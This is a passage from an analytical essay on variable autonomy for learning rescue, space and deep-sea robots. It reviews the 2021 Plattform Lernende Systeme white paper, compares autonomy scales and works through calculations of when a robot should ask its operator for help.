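# Variable autonomy for learning robots in hostile environments: how much human control to keep, and why

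## Hostile environments, learning robots and the scale from remote control to autonomy

Variable autonomy means that a robot's degree of autonomy can change during its mission. The degree of autonomy is the share of perceiving, planning and acting that the robot does at a given moment without its operator. The operator is the person who gives the robot its mission, watches it and can take control. The degree ranges from remote control, where the operator commands each movement, to full autonomy, where the robot receives a goal and works out everything else. Variable autonomy matters most in space, in the deep sea and in disaster areas, where people cannot go or go only at high risk, and where nobody can predict in detail what the robot will encounter.

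*Kompetent im Einsatz* (Beyerer et al., 2021) uses the example of a scouting robot in a rescue operation to explain why a robot's autonomy should fall and rise again during a mission. On flat, open ground, the robot moves freely and scans its surroundings without help. Among collapsed buildings, it copes less well with the same sensors and software, and the operator has to do more of the work. A level of autonomy fixed beforehand will suit only part of the route. A robot that always acts alone may get stuck in the rubble, while one that always waits for commands ties up its operator on ground it could cross by itself.

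The white paper came from a German working group on robots in hostile environments, part of an expert network that the federal research ministry founded in 2017. The group's rule is to use as much autonomy as possible and only as much human intervention as necessary. Following it requires a way to determine how much autonomy a robot has. Engineers have worked on this since the 1970s, and they still disagree about whether a number can express a robot's autonomy.

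### Places that endanger people

Beyerer and colleagues define a hostile environment as one whose conditions strain or endanger people and animals and differ from their natural habitats. They sort these environments into three groups by the danger to a person. In the first, the danger grows the longer a person stays, for example because of radiation, great altitude, shallow water, heat, cold or extreme noise. People can enter the second, which includes space and deep water, only in special protective equipment. In the third, any stay carries an unacceptable risk, because a building may collapse or explode, or because of a war or special police operation. Contaminated ground appears in both of the first two groups, so the grouping depends on the dose as well as the place. The third group includes war zones, but the same group's earlier report, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Retten, schützen,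 erkunden*, limits its scenarios to civilian missions.

The typology helps to decide whether to send a robot at all. It is a poor guide to how much control the operator should keep, because the danger to people does not predict the difficulty for a robot. A robot may drive easily across a level concrete floor where radiation is too high for people, yet it can fail within a few metres in a collapsed house with breathable air.

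Hostile environments are hard for a robot because events there are irregular, whereas a factory's owner controls the surroundings and most events on a road follow rules, with accidents as the exception. Beyerer and colleagues point out that the robot also usually starts with little prior knowledge of the place. It has to map and interpret its surroundings at the same time, and it cannot choose a safe action until it has at least a rough idea of where it is and what is happening. If it gets stuck, nobody can easily reach it to free it, and the communication channel to the operator is often slow or limited in bandwidth. The robot does meet far fewer other "road users" than a car does, although in a rescue the few people it meets may be injured or trapped.

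### Robots that learn and robots that act alone

A learning robot acts on models obtained from data, so no programmer has to write out each step, and it may keep improving those models in use. An autonomous robot reaches a given goal by itself and adapts to the situation on the way. The two properties often occur together, but a robot can have one without the other. Beyerer and colleagues give the example of an intelligent prosthesis, which learns while its wearer deliberately stays in control. Some surgical robots, by contrast, need little help but do not learn. Staff configure them with examination data on the patient's anatomy, and the robots then run a fixed program to carry out a narrow procedure, such as sewing up the incision.

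Whether such a machine counts as autonomous depends on the definition. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) calls a system automated if it follows rules that allow no deviation and leaves every other decision to an operator. Besser and Göge (2015), in *Platform Autonomy*, similarly classify a satellite that switches itself into a protective mode after a fault as automated, because they reserve "autonomy" for something closer to intelligence. The satellite would be autonomous, however, under ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, which requires only the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. Two engineers can report different degrees of autonomy for the same machine because they define the word differently.

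Robots can learn online or offline. In online learning, the model adjusts after each data record. In offline learning, it adjusts only after the whole collection of records has passed through the training. For example, a robot may navigate using what it has learned from pictures about recognising roads and paths. If it learned offline, this skill stays the same throughout the mission. If it goes on learning online, pictures from the mission can improve the skill immediately, but they can also make the robot forget what it knew before. Beyerer and colleagues write that developers often fall back on offline methods because of this forgetting. They also recommend that robots learn mainly from earlier missions and exercises, since the range of things that may happen in a hostile environment is very large, and suitable data are often scarce or poor.

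The scouting robot becomes less competent at the edge of the rubble because its models were adequate only for the earlier kind of ground. This drop does not involve any learning during the mission. With online learning, the robot could also become better or worse at the same ground while the operator watches.

### What the operator sends and what the robot decides

An operator can command a robot's every movement, name only a goal, or use one of several workable arrangements in between. Beyerer and colleagues take their list of arrangements from a 2018 report on telerobotics by the International Space Exploration Coordination Group, a forum of space agencies. To see how the arrangements differ, suppose a robot on the seabed has to take a nut off a bolt.

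In haptic telepresence, the operator moves a hand controller to send the robot a continuous stream of movement commands. The operator receives high-resolution pictures and a sense of touch, so if a nut the robot is turning sticks, the controller resists. The operator makes every operational decision.

Telemanipulation, or teledriving if the robot is a vehicle, also uses continuous commands from a hand controller, and the person again makes all the decisions. The operator works from the readings and pictures at the control station, without the immersive sense of touch. The da Vinci surgical robot works similarly. A surgeon moves its arms from a console, and the machine scales the movements down by a factor of up to five and filters out hand tremor, but it cannot move on its own. Both modes are forms of teleoperation, remote control in which the operator directly commands the robot's movements.

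Scripted control gives the operator less direct control over the robot's motion. The operator chooses among movements programmed in advance, such as "grip, turn half a circle, pull gently". The robot's controller regulates position and force while the script runs, but does not select the next action.

In supervisory control, the operator sends the robot a task, such as taking a nut off and putting it in a box. The robot needs its own sequencing system to split the task into parts, put them in order and carry them out. The operator follows the results through the data the robot sends back. The robot may try again without asking if the nut is harder to turn than usual, but it probably has to ask the operator what to do if the box is missing.

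Under autonomous decision-making, the operator no longer specifies the task, only one or more high-level goals, such as getting the pump behind the cover working again. The robot has to work out for itself that the nut must come off. It has local objectives, makes and assesses its own decisions, and has to overcome anomalies in both its plan and its execution.

The last item on the list, shared control, combines remote and autonomous control, with the operator and the robot both contributing to one movement at the same time. The operator might guide the wrench towards the bolt while the robot keeps the tool aligned and limits the force. In trading control, the person and the robot take turns instead. Much of what people call shared control is actually trading control.

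Users can give a robot less detailed instructions as it does more of the task itself. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes an example from outside the field, in which robots that help in a kitchen take orders from eye movements and brain signals. At the lowest of three levels, the user steers the robot by eye tracking, picks the object and issues each action. At the middle level, the user still picks the object and the action but only has to look at a landmark for the robot to drive there by itself. At the top level, the user conveys an intention, such as wanting a certain drink, and the robot does the navigation and handling.

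Beyerer and colleagues distinguish the modes in the list by where the operator is (far away, virtually on the spot or physically present) and how fine-grained the commands are. The granularity determines how much the robot must be able to do by itself and how good the communication channel has to be, so a long signal delay rules out the fine-grained modes first. According to the white paper, most work by robots in hostile environments in 2021 was still largely remote-controlled, with some independent assistance functions to relieve the operator.

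### Four ways to measure autonomy

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. Divers were then reaching their depth limits, and no machine could do one-off repair work alone. Having a computer do parts of the job seemed the practical option, so Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels to describe how much it did. The wording has varied since, and the list below paraphrases the version that became standard after 2000.

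| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
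| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The steps between levels are not equal. Levels 2 to 4 differ only in how the computer presents its advice. If the operator does not answer, the robot stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (2023), a review of farm robots that uses the scale, describes level 6 as giving the person a limited time to veto the robot's decision before the robot executes it. From level 7 upwards the person has no say before the robot acts, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

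The ten levels cover only decisions and their execution. A robot also has to perceive, and the scale cannot describe one that sees well but decides badly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function has its own level, so the model describes a robot with four levels instead of one. The scouting robot in the rubble might collect images entirely by itself, interpret them with some help, leave the choice of route to the operator and then drive that route under close watch.

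The model was also meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The main test of a given profile is how it affects the person's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills that fade without practice. Parasuraman and colleagues insist that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it, so a higher level on the scale is not necessarily better.

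A later American framework included the robot's environment in its measure of autonomy. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) reported the results of workshops that began in 2003 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with users and developers of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and submarines. ALFUS has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and the robot's independence from human help. Mission complexity draws on several groups of metrics, including tactical behaviour, collaboration and planning. RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining the results of several tests into a level, rather than a test or metric itself.

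The axes prevent the common mistake of assuming that a more autonomous machine is more capable. Besser and Göge compare two military aircraft in the ALFUS scheme. A slow reconnaissance drone has a complicated mission and faces difficult terrain and air defences, and its autonomy is fairly low. A hypersonic missile has a much simpler mission, most of which a good autopilot can handle, so its autonomy is fairly high, but it could not do the drone's work. When the scouting robot moves from open ground to rubble, its environment becomes more complex and its independence falls, although the robot itself has not changed. The workshop group seems to have recognised this, since it eventually renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

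Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, returned to a single scale and defined each level by who senses, who plans and who acts (the person, the robot or both). The first four of its ten levels are manual work, teleoperation, assisted teleoperation and batch processing, in which the person plans and the robot executes the plan. The fifth is decision support, in which both propose plans and the person chooses. The remaining levels are shared control with human initiative, shared control with robot initiative, executive control, supervisory control and full autonomy.

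The term "supervisory control" has two meanings. In the space agencies' list, it means that a person hands over tasks. On the scale of Beer and her co-authors, it means that the robot does the whole job while a person watches continuously and can override it. They add that an override moves the robot to a lower level, so the scale allows autonomy to change during the work. Beyerer and colleagues take up this scale when they ask how to determine a suitable degree of autonomy, and they note that the right level depends on the complexity of the task and the difficulty of the terrain.

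### Levels that manufacturers fix in advance

The best-known autonomy scale is for road vehicles. The engineering association SAE International published it in 2014, with six levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the human drives and watches the road while the system informs or assists. From level 3, the system drives under defined conditions and the human increasingly becomes a backup. At level 5, the system drives everywhere and at all times. German industry has drawn up a similar scale for factories.

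These levels describe what the manufacturer designed. Beyerer and colleagues observe that developers in both fields usually settle on one degree of autonomy during design, or on two or three that the user can switch between. A driver who turns the motorway assistant on and off changes the car's autonomy during the trip, but only between levels the developers chose in advance. This works because motorway conditions are broadly known, but it works less well for a robot that crosses a field, a flooded cellar and a heap of concrete in one afternoon.

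The white paper concludes that engineers should think of robots in hostile environments as ensembles of people and machines throughout, and that they should treat autonomy as a continuum, with the familiar levels as points on it. The second conclusion is not quite compelling. To change autonomy during a mission, a robot needs more than one setting and a good way to move between them, and three well-understood settings may serve an operator better than a sliding scale on which nobody can tell the robot's current setting. The strong part of the argument is that people should choose the degree of autonomy during the mission, because nobody knows what the ground is like before then.

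### What a single number hides

The sharpest official criticism of levels of autonomy came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), its task force found the department's studies on levels of little help to designers and recommended that the department stop using levels. The task force argued that levels lead designers to focus on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission, although it runs several functions at once and only some of them may need a person. The board wanted designers to state which cognitive functions fall to the human and which to the computer, and to expect the allocation to differ between phases of a mission.

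Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue against the idea that autonomy has a single dimension and separate self-sufficiency from self-directedness. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* defines the first as the capability to perform a task without outside help, and the second as the capability to choose one's own goals. A score that averaged the two would misdescribe both a robot that can climb any heap of rubble but has no authority to choose which heap, and one that may pick its route but gets stuck at the first kerb.

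Their other objection is that greater autonomy changes how a robot depends on people without necessarily reducing that dependence. People still need to know what the robot is doing and be able to redirect it. Designers who treat autonomy as a property of the machine alone tend to leave out the displays and signals that would let a person step in. Autonomy also varies with the task and the partner. A robot may need its operator's help to open doors but none to map the corridor, so its autonomy can only be judged for a particular task.

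*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in medical care, makes the same complaint that a single label conceals important differences. It recommends that developers report separately what the robot can sense, plan or execute, what the software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who sets goals and remains accountable. Even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

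Defenders of the scales can fairly reply that some of these criticisms apply to a version they abandoned long ago. Parasuraman and his co-authors had replaced the single number with four in 2000, and ALFUS had added mission and environment by 2007. Endsley (2018) argues in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* that whoever builds a system has to decide how much it does alone, and that levels provide a vocabulary for that decision. Levels also have uses outside design. RoboticLab mentions the need to forecast a system's performance when planning a mission, and regulations that differ by level of autonomy. Such regulations would be harder to write if each system were described by a profile with a dozen entries.

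Experimental evidence also supports distinguishing levels of automation. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people performed better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. The losses were greatest once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. This pattern should not appear if the levels are arbitrary labels. However, the result may not apply to every workplace. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the expected trade-off among professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator, and a rescue mission probably resembles that control room more than it resembles a laboratory task.

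Variable autonomy resolves half of the Defense Science Board's complaint, because the robot no longer has a single level of autonomy for the whole mission. But Beyerer and colleagues still draw the degree of autonomy as a single line over time, which hides the difference between perceiving and deciding just as numbered levels do. When autonomy drops at the edge of the rubble, the operator needs to know whether the robot can no longer see the way, can no longer choose one, or can do both but has lost its grip. The operator should help the robot perceive its surroundings in the first case, make the decision in the second, and take the controls only in the third.

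## The 2021 framework and its rule: as much autonomy as possible, only as much human intervention as necessary

Beyerer and colleagues make the robot mainly responsible for noticing when it needs an operator's help, such as when it cannot see its way, choose a route or free itself. The robot should continuously check whether it is able and allowed to do its current task alone, and call the operator if it is not. Their rule about autonomy depends on this, because an operator who has to look for every problem has little attention left.

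### An architecture without an experiment

Five researchers wrote the white paper for Plattform Lernende Systeme, the German expert network, which published it in January 2021. Jürgen Beyerer and Igor Tchouchenkov worked at the Fraunhofer institute for optronics and image exploitation. Sirko Straube, who led the project, came from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Armin Wedler from the German Aerospace Center. Thomas Deserno works in medical informatics, which is probably why a paper about space, the deep sea and disasters also mentions surgical robots. The five discussed the text with a larger working group that included a fire service researcher from Dortmund and an engineer from a nuclear emergency service.

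The white paper keeps the group's restriction to civilian missions. This restriction matters because the argument for the rule is that a robot's independence makes people safer, and that argument should not be applied to weapons.

The white paper proposes an architecture but reports no experiment, so evidence that it works has to come from elsewhere. Beyerer and colleagues call four components indispensable. The first checks whether the robot is competent for its current task, the second and third watch for ethical and legal problems, and the fourth keeps the operator informed well enough to take control at short notice. They acknowledge that most of this went beyond the state of research and technology in 2021. Robots performed well in particular scenarios but had no built-in way to monitor their own competence.

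### From the order to the report

Suppose the head of a rescue operation orders a robot to search the ground floor of a damaged house for injured people. In the workflow Beyerer and colleagues propose, the robot first has to "understand" the order, which means relating it to its internal models, goals and picture of the situation. For some tasks, it also has to check whether an authorised person gave the order.

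Next, the robot checks whether the task is permissible, and it may put questions to the operator or other authorities. The German diagram labels this step "check reliability", but the German text describes a check of permissibility. The German words for the two look alike (*Zuverlässigkeit* and *Zulässigkeit*), so the diagram's label is probably a mistake. In *Competent in use*, the English summary, Beyerer and colleagues call the step a feasibility check. Feasibility is different from permissibility, since a robot may be strong enough to break down a door without having permission to do so.

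If the task is permissible, the robot uses its models to plan it. It checks throughout planning whether it could carry out every step without help, and keeps checking during execution because the house may have changed since it made the plan. When it needs support, it proposes a degree of autonomy that suits the kind of help required, and the operator chooses. It then reports that it has finished and how far it has fulfilled the order. The robot also learns from the whole process.

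The authors list seven stages at which the robot may need help, and what it must be able to do to notice the problem.

| Stage | Problem | How the robot could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the task | It cannot understand the task | Links the task to known patterns of action and models of the environment |
| Analysing the task | The task is impermissible or beyond its abilities | Compares the task with the criteria for permissibility, and the skills it needs with those it has |
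| Planning | It cannot or may not plan the execution | Compares the planned end state with the goal |
| Checking the plan | Some steps are impossible or impermissible | Tests each step against the relevant criteria |
| Checking the preconditions | It cannot understand the situation, or cannot or may not start | Analyses its surroundings and its own state |
| Acting | It could not or was not permitted to complete the action | Compares the current state with the planned one, and the action with the criteria for permissibility |
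| Checking the results | It cannot assess the results, or they differ from the plan | Compares the states and computes the expected success of its planned actions |

The early stages are worth the effort because an operator who learns during planning that the robot cannot manage the stairs can send another machine. If the problem emerges only during execution, the robot may already be stuck halfway up. The last stage is easy to underrate, but a robot that cannot tell whether it has seen the whole room may report the room as searched when somebody is still lying behind the sofa.

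Help requests also have to make sense to the person who receives them. A robot's internal description of a situation can differ greatly from a human one, so Beyerer and colleagues want "interpreter" modules to translate human orders for the robot and the robot's requests for the human. These modules should be able to learn, and they do not have to be on board the robot.

### A curve that follows competence

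A diagram of the white paper's best-known example, the scouting robot, plots the degree of autonomy over the course of the mission. The line passes through six situations and drops between the first two, when the robot moves from open ground to buried buildings. The diagram is a conceptual sketch with no units on its axes, not a record of an actual mission.

Beyerer and colleagues label the bottom of the drawing "competence not given" and the top "competence fully available". Read literally, these labels mean that competence alone sets the degree of autonomy, which is too simple even for their own framework. If the concrete that makes the ground difficult also blocked the radio, the line in the diagram would fall just where the operator can do least to help. Beyerer and colleagues make an exception for this case elsewhere in the paper.

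### The argument for the rule

Beyerer and colleagues first argue that the rule keeps people safer, because the more of its tasks a robot can complete by itself, the less often someone has to enter the danger zone. This argument supports sending a robot more strongly than it supports making the robot autonomous, since a remotely controlled robot also keeps people out of the building. Autonomy adds to their safety only where remote control would fail, for instance when the signal does not reach the cellar and a firefighter would otherwise have to go down.

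The other argument is that operators have limited attention. Rescuers searching a large building that may collapse have several things to do in different places at once, so it makes sense to send several robots. But there are usually few operators, and each can closely supervise or steer only a few robots. If each robot handles the routine work and calls the operator only when it meets a problem it cannot solve, one person can use more robots and concentrate on the difficult decisions.

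This is the better argument, but the authors' own expectations weaken it. They expect that in many fields, including disaster response, no robot will manage every task well enough alone in the foreseeable future, so people will have to watch the robots constantly and be ready to step in. Watching also takes attention, and if an operator has to spend a third of the time watching each robot, three robots take up all of it, however rarely they ask for help. Autonomy saves attention only if the operator can trust that a robot that hasn't asked for help doesn't need it, and an operator who does stop watching may lose track of what is happening.

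### What "possible" and "necessary" already contain

Beyerer and colleagues' rule assumes that people have already settled the ethical and legal questions, and that the answers determine what counts as "possible" and "necessary". Autonomy that the law forbids therefore does not count as possible, and intervention that ethics demands counts as necessary. A robot able to move an injured person would still have to call the operator if it had no authority to move them.

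This answers the objection that the rule lets robots do whatever they technically can, but it also makes the rule very hard to break. If commanders decide for themselves what "possible" and "necessary" mean, a cautious one who has every robot steered by hand can claim that safety made this necessary, and a careless one who never looks at the screen can claim that full autonomy was possible.

The rule excludes specific behaviour only once someone has set the limits on the robot's autonomy, beforehand and independently of the rule. The questions that the authors propose for choosing a degree of autonomy include how independently the robot *may* do each part of the task and how independently it *can*. The answers set those limits. If the robot has permission to cross a yard and does so reliably, then under the rule the operator should not drive it across out of habit, and its designers should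 not make it wait for confirmation every few metres.

The authors want the robot to act alone if it can solve the task with sufficient certainty, but they do not say how much certainty is sufficient. A robot with a 60 percent chance of crossing the rubble can possibly cross it, but the framework does not specify whether it should try alone. The authors also let the operator step in whenever this might improve the mission's quality or chances of success, which is a much weaker condition than necessity. The rule therefore gives substantial guidance on what engineers should build and when a robot should ask for help, but it hardly restrains the operator, who makes the final decision anyway.

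### When a help request is worth its cost

A small illustrative calculation, which is not from the white paper, can fill the first gap. In the paper, Beyerer and colleagues only suggest that the robot could compute the expected value of success for acting alone and use that to work out how much help it needs.

Let pR be the chance that the robot succeeds alone, and pH the chance of success if the operator takes over. L is the loss from a failure, and c is the cost of asking, including the operator's time and any delay. If the robot carries on alone, the expected loss is (1 − pR) × L. If it asks, the expected loss is (1 − pH) × L + c. Asking is therefore better when

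(pH − pR) × L > c.

In this example, failure means a loss of 100 and asking the operator has a cost of 5, in whatever unit the mission uses. The robot has a 0.85 chance of getting over a wall of rubble, and the operator has a 0.95 chance of steering it over. The gain from asking is 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5, so the robot should ask. If dust and a weak signal worsen the operator's view and the operator's chance of success, pH, drops to 0.88, the gain is only 3, and the robot should carry on by itself.

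| Case | pR | pH | L | c | Gain from asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good channel | 0.85 | 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 10 | Ask |
| Poor channel | 0.85 | 0.88 | 100 | 5 | 3 | Carry on |
| Good channel, operator busy with other robots | 0.85 | 0.95 | 100 | 12 | 10 | Carry on |
| Poor channel, much greater loss from failure | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1,000 | 5 | 30 | Ask |

The robot's competence on the rubble is 0.85 in every row, yet it should ask for help in some rows and not in others. No fixed competence threshold can produce this pattern. Whether human intervention is "necessary" depends on what is at stake, how busy the operator is and how much the operator can achieve from a distance.

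The second row reproduces the exception in the white paper. Beyerer and colleagues write that it can be better to keep the robot's autonomy high even when the person is currently more competent, if low bandwidth or long delay rules out useful intervention and person and robot together perform better this way. They do not say so, but the robot needs at least a rough idea of what the operator could do over the current channel to apply this exception. A robot that assesses only its own competence would ask for help over a poor channel just as it does over a good one, because its own chance of success is the same in both cases. Beyerer and colleagues nevertheless treat this absolute assessment as the basic version and a comparison with the person as optional.

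The rule may not apply at all where communication is very poor. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's undated interview *3 Questions for Jürgen Beyerer*, Beyerer ties the rule to places where people can respond in real time. In deep water without communication and in the exploration of other planets, he says, people cannot react in time and only autonomous action works. He also insists that people must always be able to take control of an autonomous system if they think it necessary, but they cannot do this while a vehicle is out of contact. The operator's control then consists of the orders and limits given before departure, and perhaps a fixed time for the vehicle to return.

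The inequality assumes that both choices are permissible, so the robot has to check its permissions first, and a forbidden action stays forbidden however large the gain. It also offers only two choices. When neither the robot nor the operator has a good chance of success, the best course may be to back out of the rubble until the radio works again. Beyerer and colleagues suggest that certification could examine procedures for breaking off a mission safely, but their workflow has no step for breaking one off. The hardest problem is getting a trustworthy value for pR, which depends on how the robot estimates its own competence.

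### Lists of what people and machines do better

For the optional comparison between person and robot, Beyerer and colleagues suggest a Maba-Maba list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Such lists grew out of Paul Fitts's 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. Beyerer and colleagues give reasoning and perceiving as examples of what people do better, and calculating and reacting quickly to signals as examples of what machines do better. On the heap of rubble, the robot would keep its own balance and the operator would decide whether the shape under the dust is a person.

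A list like this is easy to understand and gives designers a first guess before they have any data on a new robot. It has serious weaknesses as a guide during the mission, one of which is that it goes out of date. The 2021 examples assign two strengths only to people, and one of them is perception. *KI in der Robotik* (Beyerer and Kirchner, 2025), the platform's later paper on learning robots, describes substantial progress in machine perception, including object recognition and image segmentation. If a robot learns during use, an entry could become wrong between missions.

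The lists also compare people in general with machines in general, while a help request concerns one operator, one robot and one channel. A person in the room may recognise a body under the dust better than any robot, but may do worse than a laser scanner on the spot when working from a blurred picture that arrives two seconds late. The value of pH that a list gives for the inequality therefore assumes ideal conditions, but the robot needs the value for current conditions.

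A more basic objection is that tasks cannot be divided as neatly as the entries on a list. If the robot moves and the operator interprets the pictures, somebody also has to make sure that the robot stops when the operator needs a second look. This work did not exist when one person did both, and it appears in neither column. Parasuraman and his co-authors insisted that automation changes human work, and this is an example. Assigning tasks by relative strength can also leave the person with an impossible job, such as waiting for an hour and then solving the hardest problem of the day within seconds.

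### The opposite default

Many safety engineers would choose the opposite default and keep a person in control until somebody has shown that the robot is safe alone. The two defaults often lead to the same decision. Under either one, a robot that has crossed flat ground safely thousands of times drives itself, and the operator takes over if it has just fallen twice on the same staircase.

They give different answers when there is little evidence. Suppose a robot has crossed ten similar heaps of rubble without getting stuck. A standard estimate puts its chance of crossing the next one at 11 in 12, or about 0.92. If the operator's chance is 0.95, the loss from failure is 100 and the cost of asking is 5, then the gain from asking is about 3. This is less than the cost, so under the 2021 rule the robot carries on. But a robot with a true chance of only 0.74 would also cross ten heaps about one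 time in twenty, and for that robot the gain from asking would be 21. Someone who wants proof first will therefore keep the operator in control.

In this example, asking stops being worthwhile when the robot's chance of success reaches 0.90. To rule out a lower value with the same confidence, the robot would need 29 crossings without a failure. Between the tenth heap and the twenty-ninth, the two defaults give different answers from the same data. The calculation also overstates the evidence for the robot's reliability, because it assumes that the next heap resembles the earlier ones, which nobody can promise in a collapsed building.

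The defaults also differ when the link breaks. Under the 2021 rule, a robot that judges itself competent continues its task. Under the opposite default, it stops and waits, which is harmless on a level floor but may be dangerous under a collapsing ceiling. Where there is no link for most of the mission, requiring human control until someone has proved the robot safe effectively rules out sending it.

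Human control protects people only if the person in control notices the danger. In the interview published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, Beyerer says that even experienced operators cannot always recognise a critical situation and step in soon enough, and that they find it especially hard to judge how learning has changed a robot's competence. This is a good reason to have the robot monitor itself as well, but not to rely on its judgement alone, because the component meant to provide that judgement did not exist when the rule was written.

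Beyerer and colleagues seem to have known this. Alongside the rule, they state that people cannot at present plan such missions without a human overseer, and that a person always decides whether the robot can and may carry out a task. The framework thus sets high autonomy as the goal but, for now, keeps something close to human control as the default. This combination is sensible, but the rule expresses only the goal. Starting from autonomy is reasonable for routine movement, where a failure might mean an hour's delay and some scraped paint. Starting from human control is safer for an action that could injure someone trapped in the building, or for a skill the robot has only just learned. A single mission may well call for both starting points.

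### What the platform kept in 2025

Four years later, Beyerer and Kirchner returned to variable autonomy in a broader paper, which covers space and underwater robots as well as care, crafts, recycling, fruit trees and wearable robots. They still argue that the degree of autonomy should change and that the robot should analyse its own competence. They also add a way for a robot to earn more autonomy.

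At first, a person steers the robot or demonstrates the task. The robot then uses this data to propose actions, and a person must approve each one before it acts. Later, the person corrects the robot only when necessary. After that, the robot requests help only when it meets a problem or is unsure, which the 2021 rule treats as ideal. If it then runs into something much harder, it can go back to an earlier step. The robot gains autonomy as the evidence about it grows, but Beyerer and Kirchner do not say how much evidence should move it from one step to the next.

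The 2021 framework is more specific about limits. It calls for software, independent of the robot's AI, that checks each action against written rules while the robot is running and then releases or blocks it. People can also inspect and accept a newly learned skill before the robot uses it. Both measures help with the vagueness of "possible" in the framework's rule, because the limits on what the robot may do no longer depend on its own assessment. But they cover only what someone could write down in advance, and the surprises of a collapsed house will often fall outside that.

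One of the 2025 examples reverses the rule. A robotic exoskeleton, which supports the wearer's movements, should ideally help as much as necessary and as little as possible, so that people with impairments use the strength they have. The wearer's effort is part of the purpose of rehabilitation, whereas a robot working in rubble should reduce its operator's effort. The case for maximum autonomy therefore applies to places where human effort is dangerous or scarce, not to robot design in general. Even for those places, Beyerer and Kirchner list seamless switching between levels of autonomy among the goals that researchers have yet to achieve.

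## How a robot judges its own competence

A robot can call its operator at the right moment only if it can reasonably estimate its own chance of success. Beyerer and colleagues call the robot's running check of its abilities and permissions a competence analysis. The analysis covers the skills the task requires, the skills the robot has, the options currently open to it, and the current restrictions, including rules and technical limits.

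The robot combines the four factors into one result and uses it to select one of nine modes between full teleoperation and full autonomy. The modes are adapted from the scale of Beer, Fisk and Rogers. As the result improves, the operator gives coarser instructions, moving from control signals to scripts, then subtasks and finally goals.

Beyerer and colleagues write that in 2021 robots could not yet judge their own competence, so people had to judge it from experience, with few standard criteria. In his interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Beyerer says that measuring how competence changes during a mission is still an open research problem.

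### Why a weighted average is not enough

The white paper gives the example of a robot that has mastered exploring unknown terrain but has got stuck and cannot free itself. Its skills match the task, but it has no real options left, so the operator has to steer it.

Beyerer and colleagues describe the result of the analysis as a weighted function of the four factors, but they don't give the weights or the formula. A weighted average, the obvious choice, would fail on their example of the stuck robot. Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 favours autonomy. The robot scores 0.8 because the task is fairly easy, 0.9 for its skills, 0.9 because few restrictions apply, and 0 for its options. With equal weights, the average is 0.65. If the nine modes divide the scale evenly, this score selects the sixth mode, shared control led by the robot, which would not help because the robot cannot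 move.

Taking the lowest of the four scores would give 0 and select full teleoperation, as the example requires. Beyerer and colleagues stress that the result should not depend on one factor alone, which is sensible for small differences in skill. But when a robot has no options, or a rule forbids it to act, one factor must decide the result. Even then, teleoperation helps a robot with no options only if the operator can think of a manoeuvre that its software lacks.

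The robot has to repeat the analysis at all seven stages of the white paper's workflow. It needs different evidence at different stages, from a stored list of skills when an order comes in to the latest sensor readings during the work. Researchers have developed methods for several stages, but each covers only part of the workflow.

### Learning what the operator will allow

One way to find out where a robot needs help is to record where people help it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues built a planner on this idea in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). The planner uses three models: one of the surroundings, including the likely results and costs of each action; one of the levels of autonomy that people currently allow; and one that predicts how the operator will respond.

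The planner has four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, the operator carries out the action by remote or manual control. With verified autonomy, the robot asks for approval before it acts. With supervised autonomy, it acts while somebody watches and can override it. With unsupervised autonomy, it acts without human involvement.

The robot plans each action together with a level of autonomy, for instance "open this door, with approval". It looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, counting the operator's time. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) defines the problem so that the plan may use only the levels that people have allowed for that action in that situation.

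An example with invented numbers shows why the robot has to predict the operator's response. Suppose asking for approval carries a penalty of 2, and having the operator open the door by remote control carries a penalty of 10. If the operator approves with probability p, and otherwise opens the door by remote control, the expected penalty for asking is 2 + (1 − p) × 10. The penalty for handing over at once is 10. Asking is therefore better if p is above 0.2, and the robot has to learn from experience whether it is.

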